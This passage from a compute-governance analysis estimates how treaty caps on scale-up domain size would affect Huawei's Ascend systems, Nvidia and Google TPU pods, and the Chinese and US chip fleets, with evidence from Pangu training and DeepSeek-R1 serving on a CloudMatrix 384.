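If each Ascend 950 delivers the product page's 1.78 petaFLOP/s rather than 2, matching a Rubin rack takes about 1,410 of them. They would fill 22 cabinets and, at Huawei's figure of about 100 kW per cabinet, draw about 2.2 MW, not counting the network.

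The break-even count rises and falls as each company releases new chips. It was 720 for the 910C against the GB300, fell to 540 with the Ascend 950, jumps to 1,260 with Rubin and should drop to about 650 when the Ascend 960 arrives. So a gap of 17.5 times would last for most of 2027 only if Huawei misses its new date or makes few 960s at first. For 2028, Epoch AI expects a Rubin Ultra to have 9 to 18 times the FP4 compute of an Ascend 960. Its central estimate of 38 petaFLOP/s gives a break-even count of about 700, and the top of its range gives nearly 1,300. Huawei plans to double its chip's compute again with the Ascend 970 late that year, but Nvidia's Feynman is also due in 2028. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

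Compute also remains Huawei's weakest point. A 1,024-chip Atlas 950 has 2.6 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin rack but only about 81% of its FP4 compute, even at the headline rate. A Rubin chip reads its memory at 22 TB/s and an Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, at 4 TB/s, so it takes about 400 Ascends to match the rack's memory bandwidth. It takes about 155 to match its total link bandwidth.

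### What caps of 72, 576, 1,024 and 8,192 chips remove

The next table gives the share of domain compute that each system would lose under a cap.

| System | Chips in the domain | Cap of 72 | Cap of 576 | Cap of 1,024 | Cap of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as shown in Shanghai | 1,024 | 93% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Atlas 950, advertised maximum | 8,192 | 99% | 93% | 88% | 0% |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 98% | 86% | 75% | 0% |
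| Atlas 960, as planned in 2025 | 15,488 | over 99% | 96% | 93% | 47% |
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feynman, as expected | 1,152 | 94% | 50% | 11% | 0% |

The compute each side has left under the cap also depends on chip speed. The figures below are in petaFLOP/s at FP4 and use Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra and a maximum of 4,096 chips for the Ascend 960.

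| Cap | Ascend 950 | Ascend 960 | Rubin NVL72 | Rubin Ultra NVL576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 144 | 281 | 2,520 | 2,736 |
| 576 | 1,152 | 2,250 | 2,520 | 21,888 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,000 | 2,520 | 21,888 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 16,000 | 2,520 | 21,888 |

A cap of 72 would not constrain Nvidia at first. Huawei would be limited to a single cabinet of 64 chips, which it already sells, with about a twentieth of the compute of a Rubin rack. But if the NVL576 ships in 2028, the same cap would limit Nvidia to a scale-up domain 88% smaller than it could otherwise build. The reported delay lengthens the period in which a US negotiator could offer a cap of 72 without giving anything up. A Chinese negotiator would want Nvidia's loss measured against its plans for 2028, and would probably still find it smaller than Huawei's.

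The cap of 576 is the most lopsided of the four over time, and it comes closest to holding the weaker side in place while the stronger side carries out its existing plans. The cap is eight times the size of Nvidia's current domain and equals exactly nine of Huawei's cabinets. It would let Nvidia's domain compute grow almost ninefold, from 2,520 to about 21,900 petaFLOP/s, while Huawei would have to cut the Atlas 960E by 86%.

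Under a cap of 1,024 chips, Huawei could keep the machine it showed in Shanghai. That machine has 14 times as many chips as a Rubin rack but less FP4 compute, so allowing it gives Huawei no lead. The same number of Ascend 960s would have 1.6 times the compute of a Rubin rack but less than a fifth of an NVL576's.

A limit of 8,192 chips would stop only the 15,488-chip plan, so the last row of the table also shows what happens with no cap, except for that plan. In that row, the NVL576 has more domain compute than either of Huawei's systems. If Nvidia can build it in quantity, Huawei's lead in domain compute disappears even without a treaty.

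### Why 8,192 chips are not 114 racks of 72

All these losses are calculated as if a domain were a single pool of compute. That is fair for a Rubin rack and for the CloudMatrix 384, since both have non-blocking networks. Epoch AI argues that Huawei cannot maintain a non-blocking network across thousands of chips and has to arrange them in a hierarchy, which Huawei calls UB-Mesh. The lowest level is a rack of 64 chips. Sixteen racks make a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight groups, for a total of 8,192. Neighbouring chips have short, strong connections, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested.

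Huawei's headline figure of 1 TB/s is only the rate at which one chip can send data into this network. The bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half, would be more useful. In a non-blocking Rubin rack, 36 chips can each send 1.8 TB/s to the other half, for a total of about 65 TB/s. A non-blocking network of 8,192 Huawei chips at 1 TB/s each would need 4,096 TB/s. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has not published its system's actual bisection bandwidth or the bandwidth between pairs of chips.

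Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that chips can use their full 1 TB/s inside a group of 1,024, but the links out of each group carry only 0.25 TB/s per chip. When every chip sends equal amounts of data to all the others, seven eighths of the data has to leave its group. Each chip can then sustain only about 0.29 TB/s, less than a third of the headline rate and about a sixth of Rubin's. A cap of 1,024 chips would nominally shrink the domain by 88%, but traffic within each group would run as before, and the owner would lose only the 0.25 TB/s per chip between groups. If an ordinary scale-out network supplied 0.1 TB/s per chip instead, as it does between Nvidia's racks, bandwidth between groups would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 TB/s per chip, affecting only traffic that a good programmer would already have tried to minimize.

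The Atlas 960E's bandwidth between cabinets can be roughly estimated from its optical parts. Huawei lists 5,500 optical units of 7.2 terabits a second each, or about 1.2 TB/s per chip. In the CloudMatrix 384, each optical link has a module at both ends. If the new system works the same way, only 0.6 TB/s per chip can travel by fibre, about half the 1.1 TB/s that Epoch AI derives from the 2025 plan for an Ascend 960's link. But 陶 reports that the Atlas 950's network cabinets contain optical switches, which redirect light without converting it and so need no modules of their own. If the Atlas 960E uses similar switches, the whole 1.2 TB/s might be usable. The parts list is therefore compatible with both a network that halves the bandwidth between cabinets and one that preserves it.

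Low bandwidth between distant chips is not always a handicap, either. Epoch AI notes that traffic between a model's experts is mostly very small messages, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than its bandwidth. 陶 gives a round-trip time of 3 microseconds for the Atlas 950. For traffic between experts, a cap of 1,024 could remove more useful capacity than the bandwidth example suggests.

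The hierarchy also makes a cap on chip count easier to satisfy on paper. Huawei could sell the eight groups of an Atlas 950 as eight domains of 1,024 chips and describe the switches between them as a scale-out network. The nominal domain would shrink by 88% while the hardware stayed the same. Nvidia could do the same with the eight racks of an NVL576. The boundary of a domain is already unclear when whole systems are joined together. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026) reports that customers can join several Ascend 960 systems into clusters of up to 512,000 chips, using either UnifiedBus, the protocol that Huawei uses inside a domain, or a standard Ethernet-based method. A treaty that defined a domain by its protocol might count such a cluster as one domain if it used UnifiedBus and as 125 if it used Ethernet. For the cap to be meaningful, the treaty would also have to limit the bandwidth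 between domains.

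## From single systems to national fleets: Google's TPU pods and China's mixed stock

The comparisons so far use Nvidia to represent the United States and Huawei to represent China, but neither company is a good proxy for its country. Google designs its own chips and joins more than 9,000 of them in one fast network. China still owns many Nvidia chips, mostly in servers of eight, which no plausible cap would affect. A cap may therefore restrict China less than its effect on Huawei suggests, and it may restrict Google even if it doesn't affect Nvidia's systems.

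### Google's pods and other American systems

Google calls its chips tensor processing units, or TPUs. The 2025 generation, Ironwood, comes in pods of 9,216 chips, according to Epoch AI. (Google's "pod" is a commercial name, unrelated to the isolated pods of treaty proposals.) *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two successors that Google announced in April 2026. The TPU 8t is mainly for training and comes in a "superpod" of 9,600 chips. The TPU 8i is mainly for serving models and comes in pods of up to 1,152.

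ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* puts a full TPU 8t superpod at 121 exaFLOP/s of FP4 compute, which is 48 times as much as a Rubin rack. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists two petabytes of shared high-bandwidth memory for the superpod, twice as much as Huawei lists for the Atlas 960E.

Google also makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. A TPU 8t has 12.6 petaFLOP/s at FP4, about a third of Rubin's 35, so matching a Rubin rack takes 200 TPUs. A cap on chip count would therefore penalize a strategy that an American company uses too.

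Other US designers build systems of similar size to Nvidia's. Amazon joins 64 of its Trainium2 chips in a system it calls an UltraServer, and up to 144 in the Trainium3 version. AMD has mostly sold servers of eight chips, but its Helios rack, announced for 2026, holds 72. The table shows the share of domain compute that each system would lose under two caps. For comparison, it includes the Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in Shanghai.

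| System | Chips in the domain | Cap of 72 | Cap of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 0% | 0% |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 50% | 0% |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | 94% | 11% |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 99% | 89% |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 99% | 89% |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as shown in Shanghai | 1,024 | 93% | 0% |

A cap of 1,024 chips would not affect the Shanghai machine but would cut an Ironwood pod to one ninth of its size. Google's capped domain would still have more computing power, because 1,024 TPU 8t chips have 12.9 exaFLOP/s at FP4 and 1,024 Ascend 950s have about 2.

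Gupta and Mugazambi describe a TPU 8i pod as 36 groups, each with eight boards of four chips, which makes 1,152 chips. They also say that up to 1,024 are active, so the other 128 are presumably spares. A cap of 1,024 chips would allow the pod only if it applied to active chips rather than installed ones.

### Whether a torus is one domain

Google could argue that its large pods are not single domains. Nvidia's chips communicate through switches, but Ironwood and the TPU 8t use a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip connects directly to six neighbours and every row wraps around to form a ring. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between, and the longest route goes halfway around a ring in each of the three dimensions. For a torus of 8 × 8 × 16, or 1,024 chips, Gupta and Mugazambi calculate this as 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. If the 9,600 chips in a TPU 8t superpod are arranged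 as 20 × 20 × 24, which is one possible arrangement, the longest route is 32 hops.

Bandwidth between distant chips is correspondingly low. ITPro reports that each TPU 8t has 19.2 terabits a second of scale-up bandwidth. If that counts both directions, a chip can send 1.2 TB/s, or 0.2 TB/s on each of its six links. Cutting the superpod in half across its longest side would cut 400 rings in two places each, so 800 links carry data from one half to the other, for a total of 160 TB/s. A non-blocking network would need 1.2 TB/s for each of the 4,800 chips in a half, or 5,760 TB/s, 36 times as much.

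When every chip sends equal amounts of data to all the others, half of the traffic has to cross that cut. The 4,800 chips in one half share 160 TB/s, so each can send 33 GB/s across and about 67 GB/s in all. That is only about a third more than the 400 gigabits a second, or 50 GB/s, that each chip gets from the scale-out network outside the superpod. For traffic between neighbours, the superpod is much faster than the scale-out network, and Gupta and Mugazambi say that such traffic is typical of training dense models (those without experts). They chose a different layout for the TPU 8i, with at most seven hops between any two chips, because chips running models with experts have to reach one another at random.

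Xu and colleagues offer a definition of a domain that an inspector could apply, based on common addressing, routing and management. A torus pod is one domain under that definition, but under their measure of effective size it is one domain for some jobs and many small ones for others. A treaty should count it as one, because exempting every network that slows down with distance would exempt Huawei's 8,192-chip design along with Google's pods, and the cap would then apply only to non-blocking systems such as the CloudMatrix 384.

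An inspector could not tell by counting racks whether a pod complied with a cap on scale-up domains. Epoch AI describes Ironwood pods as cubes of 64 chips joined by optical circuit switches, which Google can reconfigure. Google could presumably comply with a cap of 1,024 chips by setting the switches so that no more than 16 cubes connect, then restore the full pod the same way, without moving a chip.

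### What China's stock consists of

Huawei itself produces a mix of Ascend chips, and which ones it can make depends largely on the kind of memory available. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | about 380,000 | A slower type than high-bandwidth memory |
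| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about 340,000 | Older Samsung stock and parts smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | about 160,000 | Chinese-made for 240,000 chips, smuggled for 80,000 |

The third column uses Epoch AI's conversion, which divides a chip's 8-bit rate by the H100's. For the 910C, it compares 16-bit rates instead. The column's sum matches Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI calls the exact mix of chips uncertain and its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

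It is less clear how many of these chips are in large domains. According to TechNode, Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes, up from the 300 or so that Eric Xu mentioned a year earlier. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 50,000 910Cs in 2024 and 600,000 in 2025. Adding this year's 430,000 brings the total to 1.08 million, so roughly 36% of all 910Cs would be in supernodes. The share would be lower if some supernodes have fewer than 384 chips.

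Nvidia chips still made up more than half of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels since 2022. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of another 660,000 smuggled in, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Huawei produced about 710,000 in 2024 and 2025 combined.

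Most of China's Nvidia chips are probably in small domains. Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, in servers of eight. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, some for whole servers and some for single cards. The newer Blackwell chips usually come in racks of 72, so smugglers may have brought in some of those racks too, but a cap of 72 would allow them.

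Other Chinese designers add less. Cambricon, the best documented, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's compute, and has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. Global Times reports that JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 chips, but a domain cap would not limit the size of a cluster.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these chips in its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). A cap would affect rented chips only through any obligations it placed on the countries that host them.

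### A measure for a whole fleet

These parts can be combined into one number. Let *w* be the share of a fleet's compute that one type of system supplies. As before, a cap of *N* chips costs a system with *n* chips per domain 1 − *N*/*n* of its domain compute, or nothing if *n* is within the cap. The fleet loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its *w*:

*L* = Σ *w* × max(0, 1 − *N*/*n*)

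If half of a fleet's compute is in domains of 384 chips and half is in servers of eight, then under a cap of 72 chips the average percentage loss of domain size, weighted by compute, is 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 0%, or about 41%. This figure does not measure lost output.

The example below covers everything each side will have acquired by the end of 2026. The compute figures come from Epoch AI or extend its estimates, while most domain sizes are assumptions.

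| Part of the fleet | Million H100-equivalents | Chips per domain | Loss at 72 | Loss at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | |
| Nvidia chips, bought or smuggled by 2025 | 1.06 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Ascend 910C in supernodes | 0.30 | 384 | 81% | 0% |
| Other Ascend 910C | 0.54 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.16 | 1,024 | 93% | 0% |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.38 | 64 | 0% | 0% |
| Ascend 910B and Cambricon | 0.38 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
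| **Whole fleet** | **2.82** | | **14%** | **0%** |
| **United States** | | | | |
| Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips to 2025 | 14.2 | 72 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia and AMD, 2026 | 23.9 | 72 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon, 2026 | 0.9 | 144 | 50% | 0% |
| TPUs to 2025 | 4.0 | 256 | 72% | 0% |
| TPUs, 2026 | 6.0 | 9,216 | 99% | 89% |
| **Whole fleet** | **49.0** | | **19%** | **11%** |

The Chinese part assumes that Cambricon meets its target and excludes any Nvidia chips China acquires in 2026. Those chips would probably come in servers of eight and would lower the percentage.

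The American part of the table counts every US-designed chip outside China, including those in allied countries. The figure of 4 million for older TPUs comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The table treats all of these TPUs as being in pods of 256, the size Google uses for its cheaper TPU models, although some are in much larger pods. Epoch AI reports that TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The table assumes 1 million in each of the first two quarters and another 2 million in the fourth. For AMD and Amazon, it extends the rates of late 2025, which Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts at 226,000 a quarter for AMD and 221,000 for Amazon.

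Under these assumptions, both caps shrink American domains by a larger share than Chinese ones, the opposite of the result for Huawei and Nvidia. The estimates are rough, especially for China.

| | Cap of 72 | Range | Cap of 1,024 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14% | 6–50% | 0% | 0–19% |
| United States | 19% | 16–21% | 11% | 5–18% |

The top of the Chinese range assumes that every 910C is in a supernode, that every Ascend 950 is in a domain of 8,192 chips, and that smuggling matches the lowest estimate. The bottom assumes that smuggling matches the highest estimate and that no Ascend 950 is in a domain larger than one cabinet. For the United States, the high case assumes that all TPUs are in pods of 9,216 chips. The low case assumes that only half of the 2026 TPUs are in such pods, with the rest in pods of 256, and that Amazon's domains stay at 64 chips.

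The evidence isn't enough to tell whether China or the United States would lose a larger share at a cap of 72 chips. If Huawei had about 1,600 full-size supernodes instead of 1,000, the central estimates for the two countries would be equal. The finding that the United States would lose a larger share at a cap of 1,024 is more robust. For China to lose as large a share, about two thirds of all Ascend 950s would have to be in full 8,192-chip systems, and there is no public evidence that any customer has even one.

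The American loss depends more on whether the treaty counts a torus network as a scale-up domain than on any of these assumptions. If the treaty exempted torus networks, the loss would fall to about 1% under a cap of 72 and to nothing under a cap of 1,024, and the cap would again bind mainly on China. Who owns the chips matters less. According to Epoch AI, national computing projects outside the United States supplied 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Removing that share of Nvidia's chips from the American fleet raises the loss only to about 21% under the cap of 72 and 12% under the cap of 1,024.

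The American loss also falls almost entirely on Google and its customers, including Anthropic. Google could shift some of its spending to Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and it already owns non-TPU chips equivalent to about a million H100s. Huawei's customers have no legal supplier of equally strong chips in small domains unless Washington lets Nvidia sell them some, so the same percentage loss would be harder on them.

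China's percentage is also likely to rise as Huawei's large systems replace the old Nvidia servers and small Ascend servers that keep the average low. For Huawei's 2026 output alone, the same assumptions give a loss of 28% at a cap of 72, twice the figure for China's whole fleet.

### Does scarcity make the cap matter less or more?

These percentages apply to fleets of very different sizes. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter were more than twice Huawei's output for the year. Epoch AI also estimates that an Ascend-based data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

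This disparity suggests that a domain cap is a secondary matter for China. Suppose a cap cut the efficiency of every Ascend produced in 2026 by 10%, a deliberately harsh assumption, since most of them are not in large domains. Huawei would lose the equivalent of 88,000 H100s, about what Nvidia produces in a day and a half. Nvidia's annual output would go from 26 times Huawei's to 29 times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei's attempt to replace quality with quantity is failing anyway, for lack of output. Even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, far more than most analysts expect, they would provide only 2% as much compute as Nvidia's total, by the paper's estimate. On this view, memory supply and manufacturing determine what China can do, and treaty rules on how chips are connected would make little difference.

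But a country with few chips also finds it harder to replace lost efficiency. A buyer who loses 10% can restore the original output with 11% more chips. An American company can usually get them if it pays enough. Huawei would need another 98,000 H100-equivalents, or about 190,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei has enough suitable memory for only 320,000 of those chips this year. Making domains larger is also one of the few improvements China can make without foreign manufacturing equipment.

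Scarcity alone doesn't make a percentage loss of compute worse. If each doubling of compute brings the same benefit, losing 10% does the same harm whether a country has 3 million H100-equivalents or 50 million. The loss is worse for China only if it can't buy replacements, or if the loss leaves it with too little compute for some important project. The memory shortage makes the first condition very likely. The second is less clear, because a government can concentrate scarce chips on its most important work. This year's 950DTs would be enough for 39 full systems of 8,192 chips, if Huawei can make systems of that size work.

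The gap in output between the two countries affects their balance of computing power far more than a domain cap could in 2026. But the high cost of replacing lost efficiency matters more to a Chinese negotiator deciding what to demand in return for accepting a cap.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over China's domestic supply in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9. China would then have many more chips, but they would be weaker relative to Nvidia's, so it would have more reason to connect them in large domains. A cap that China could accept with little loss in 2026 might be one of its main constraints by 2028.

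## What a large domain is worth in training and in serving models

The fleet percentages measure lost domain size, not lost work. Huawei has published results that help estimate the lost work. Its training results come from systems with small domains, and its serving results come from a system with a large one.

### Training Pangu on small domains

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes servers with fast internal links and a much slower network between them. The engineers kept each tensor-parallel group of eight chips inside one server, so the domain was in effect eight chips. Huawei reported 30.0% utilization.

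The experts of each layer are spread across 32 chips in four servers, so tokens have to cross the slow network to reach them. Each token goes to eight experts, and sending it to each one separately could put eight copies on that network. Huawei's software instead sends one copy to each of the other three servers, where the chips pass it on over their fast links. The engineers also scheduled communication to run during computation, and they report that this hid 95% of the communication.

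These figures give a rough upper limit on the gain from a larger domain. If communication took as long as computation, the exposed 5% would add about 5% to the running time. Chips also sat idle 10.5% of the time waiting for work from other pipeline stages, and a larger domain might have allowed a shorter pipeline. Removing both losses would let the same chips do about 17% more work. Small domains therefore probably reduced this job's output by no more than 15%.

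Other problems lowered utilization more. It began at about 19%. Better overlap of communication raised it by 11%, while better use of memory and faster instructions from the servers' CPUs raised it by about 16% each. Immature software can also stop a job altogether. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

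Utilization also doesn't measure what a developer loses by designing a model to suit the machine, as Huawei did. Its engineers simulated many combinations of width, depth and number of experts and kept the one that ran best. In the simulations, making the model narrower reduced performance by 4% to 25%. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that, for a smaller model, Huawei cut expert parallelism from four to two to reduce traffic. A developer with small domains may have to reject designs that would learn better but run slowly.

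Comparing utilization between companies doesn't isolate the effect of the domain either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilization for training on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. That is lower than Pangu's 30%, but the models, the software and the chips' peak rates all differ. At 21%, a B300 still does 0.47 petaFLOP/s of useful work, which is 60% of an Ascend 910C's peak.

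### Why weaker chips need more of the fast network

Suppose one developer trains a model on *n* Blackwell chips and another wants to finish in the same time on Ascend 910Cs. An Ascend has 0.31 times the compute of a Blackwell, so the second developer needs about 3.2*n* chips and has to split the training work across all of them.

One option is to train 3.2 times as many copies of the model, each at a third of the speed. Every copy then gets a smaller share of the batch, which is the text that the model processes between two corrections of its parameters. Engineers can't keep enlarging the batch to compensate, because beyond a certain size more text barely improves each correction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show what happens to a pipeline when the shares get small:

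idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *im*)

Here *p* is the number of pipeline stages, *m* is the number of portions into which each copy's share of the batch is split, and *i* is the number of separate runs of layers that each stage holds. Pangu has 16 stages with two runs of layers each, and its idle share of 10.5% corresponds to 64 portions. With 3.2 times as many copies and the same batch, each copy would have only 20 portions, so the idle share would rise to 15/55, or 27%, and the chips would lose about 19% of their output. A newer schedule eliminates idle time but needs at least 2*p* − 1 portions. For this pipeline the minimum is 31, so the schedule would work with 64 portions but not with 20.

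The other option is to keep the same number of copies and divide each layer among 3.2 times as many chips. This keeps the pipeline full but increases the traffic. In every exchange within a tensor-parallel group of *t* chips, each chip sends 2(*t* − 1)/*t* times the size of the layer's output. That factor is close to 2 for any large group, so a chip that does less of the arithmetic still sends about as much data.

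The table applies this to the earlier example, in which eight chips process 8,192 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B. Matching eight Blackwell chips takes 26 Ascend chips.

| | 8 Blackwell chips | 26 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the arithmetic, at peak | 0.33 s | 0.33 s |
| Data each chip sends per exchange | 470 MB | 516 MB |
| Data the whole group sends per exchange | 3.8 GB | 13.4 GB |
| Communication time inside a domain | 0.13 s | 0.37 s |
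| Communication time at 100 GB/s per chip | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |

The Ascends move 3.6 times as much data for the same arithmetic. Even inside a domain, their communication takes longer than their computation unless the software can hide some of it. At 100 GB/s per chip, the speed of the network outside an Nvidia rack, both groups would spend most of their time waiting for data. Each group therefore has to fit inside a domain, and the Ascend group needs a domain more than three times as large.

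A cap of 72 chips allows both groups, while a cap of eight would allow only Nvidia's. Under a cap of 72, Huawei can match any tightly connected group of up to 22 Blackwell chips. But by Epoch AI's figures for 4-bit arithmetic, 72 Ascend 950s match only four Rubin chips. Matching a group of eight Rubins would take 140 Ascend 950s, nearly twice the cap.

For very large groups of chips, engineers can slice a layer along both its dimensions, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the total traffic per training step at about 8*bL*√(*d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>*t*), where *b* is the batch in tokens, *L* the number of layers and *t* the number of chips. Traffic grows with the square root of the number of chips, so 3.2 times as many chips send 1.8 times as much data.

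They also calculate how small a slice can get before the chip has to wait for its links. For a square slice of width *w*, computation grows with *w*<sup>2</sup> but communication only with *w*. The two take equal time when

*w* = 4*C* / 3*B*

where *C* is the number of multiplications the chip does per second (each with an addition) and *B* is the number of values its link carries per second. With 16-bit numbers, *w* is about 3,700 for a Blackwell chip in its rack and 3,000 for an Ascend in a CloudMatrix 384. Llama's largest layers measure 16,384 by 53,248, so the formula allows about 64 Blackwell chips or 99 Ascends to share one. If a Blackwell chip has only 100 GB/s, *w* rises to about 33,000, and dividing the layer even between two chips would leave them waiting.

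An individual Ascend chip is slightly easier to keep busy than a Blackwell chip because its link is faster relative to its compute. But a developer needs more Ascend chips in the same scale-up domain, and a cap on chip count limits how many the domain can hold.

### How large a training run has to be

In training, developers can combine both options, and they have no reason to cut layers more finely until the batch can't be split any further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the best combinations for three-month training runs to find the run size at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

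With H100s in servers of eight, this happens at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations for a dense model and 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> for one with experts. If Nvidia's fast network could join any number of H100s, the thresholds would rise to 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>29</sup>. An unlimited domain would therefore allow efficient runs 10 to 20 times larger. Beyond the threshold, utilization falls gradually, typically in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips reduces it by 16% to 21%.

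China is far from being able to train a dense model so large that eight-chip domains become a serious handicap. Its whole fleet at the end of 2026, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, could perform roughly 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in three months at 40% utilization, less than half of what such a run would require. The American fleet is 17 times as large and could complete one, but at 2024 rental prices the run would cost tens of billions of dollars.

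These results depend heavily on the assumed batch of about 4 million tokens. The threshold grows with the square of the batch, so if developers could use only half that batch, the threshold for dense models would fall to 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, within reach of China's whole fleet. The model is also optimistic, because it ignores chip failures and sends each token to only one expert. Pangu's engineers had to work hard to hide communication on just 6,000 chips. In practice, small domains cause losses well before the theoretical limit, and the size of those losses depends on the software.

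### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix 384

A developer can make up for slow chips in training by running more copies of the model, but more copies do not give any one user a faster reply, because each copy still has to produce its next token in time. Serving is therefore a stronger reason than training to join many weak chips in one domain.

Zuo and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 chips of one CloudMatrix 384. Six groups of 16 chips read the users' prompts (prefill), and one group of 160 chips wrote the answers token by token (decode). A cap of 72 chips per domain would not affect the prefill groups, but it would force the decode group, which had five eighths of the chips, to shrink or span several domains.

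They compared the decode results with published results from Nvidia clusters, where traffic between servers crosses a slower network. One of these clusters ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

| System | Tokens per second per chip | Time per token | Tokens per second per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 1,943 | 49 ms | 1.29 |
| H100 with SGLang | 2,172 | 56 ms | 1.10 |
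| H800, DeepSeek's public service | 1,850 | about 50 ms | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 2,325 | about 50 ms | 1.17 |

The CloudMatrix 384 decodes more tokens per unit of peak compute than the Nvidia clusters, which produce 9% to 28% less. Huawei presents this as evidence for its design. But decode usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, because chips read the model's parameters again for every token. An Ascend 910C reads memory at 3.2 TB/s and an H100 at 3.35 TB/s. For each TB/s of bandwidth, the Ascend produces 607 tokens per second and the H100 produces 648, so the large domain no longer leads.

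The tests also used different batch sizes and software. Epoch AI notes that serving software alone can change performance on identical hardware more than tenfold. The comparison is therefore consistent with a large domain adding anywhere from nothing to 39% to decode output.

A narrower test shows that the fast network speeds up the two exchanges that expert parallelism needs in each layer, one to send tokens to their experts and one to bring back the results. Zuo and colleagues found that these took 152 and 149 microseconds on the CloudMatrix 384, with experts on 256 dies, and 194 and 360 microseconds with experts on 256 H800s. The H800s took 253 microseconds longer in total. One layer takes about 1,260 microseconds in Huawei's decode system. If Huawei's chips had to wait for all of the extra 253 microseconds in each layer, their output would fall by about 17%.

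Software can hide part of that delay. If a chip splits its batch in two, it can compute on one half while the other half is in transit. This raised decode output by 6% to 9% on the CloudMatrix 384, while SGLang's developers reported a 35% gain on H100s. The gain is larger on the H100s because they have more waiting time to hide. A developer with small domains can recover some of the loss through better programming.

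The clearest comparison comes from Zuo and colleagues, who kept the chips and the job the same and changed only the network that carried stored results from earlier in a conversation. Reusing these results saves the chips from processing the same text again. Prefill output was up to 1.52 times as high on the fast network as on the data centre's ordinary network, so using the slower one reduces prefill output by up to 34%.

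A cap of 72 would probably do much less harm. It would still let nine servers share their stored data at full speed, and the operator could send returning users to the domain that holds their data. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that other serving systems already route requests this way, but argue that it complicates scheduling and can overload some chips while others are idle.

### Wide expert parallelism under a cap of 72

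In the decode group, each of the 320 dies holds a single expert per layer, an arrangement called wide expert parallelism. Epoch AI explains that this suits large groups of weak chips because each chip has fewer experts to run and the group has more total memory and memory bandwidth. It also requires more communication, which the software has to manage.

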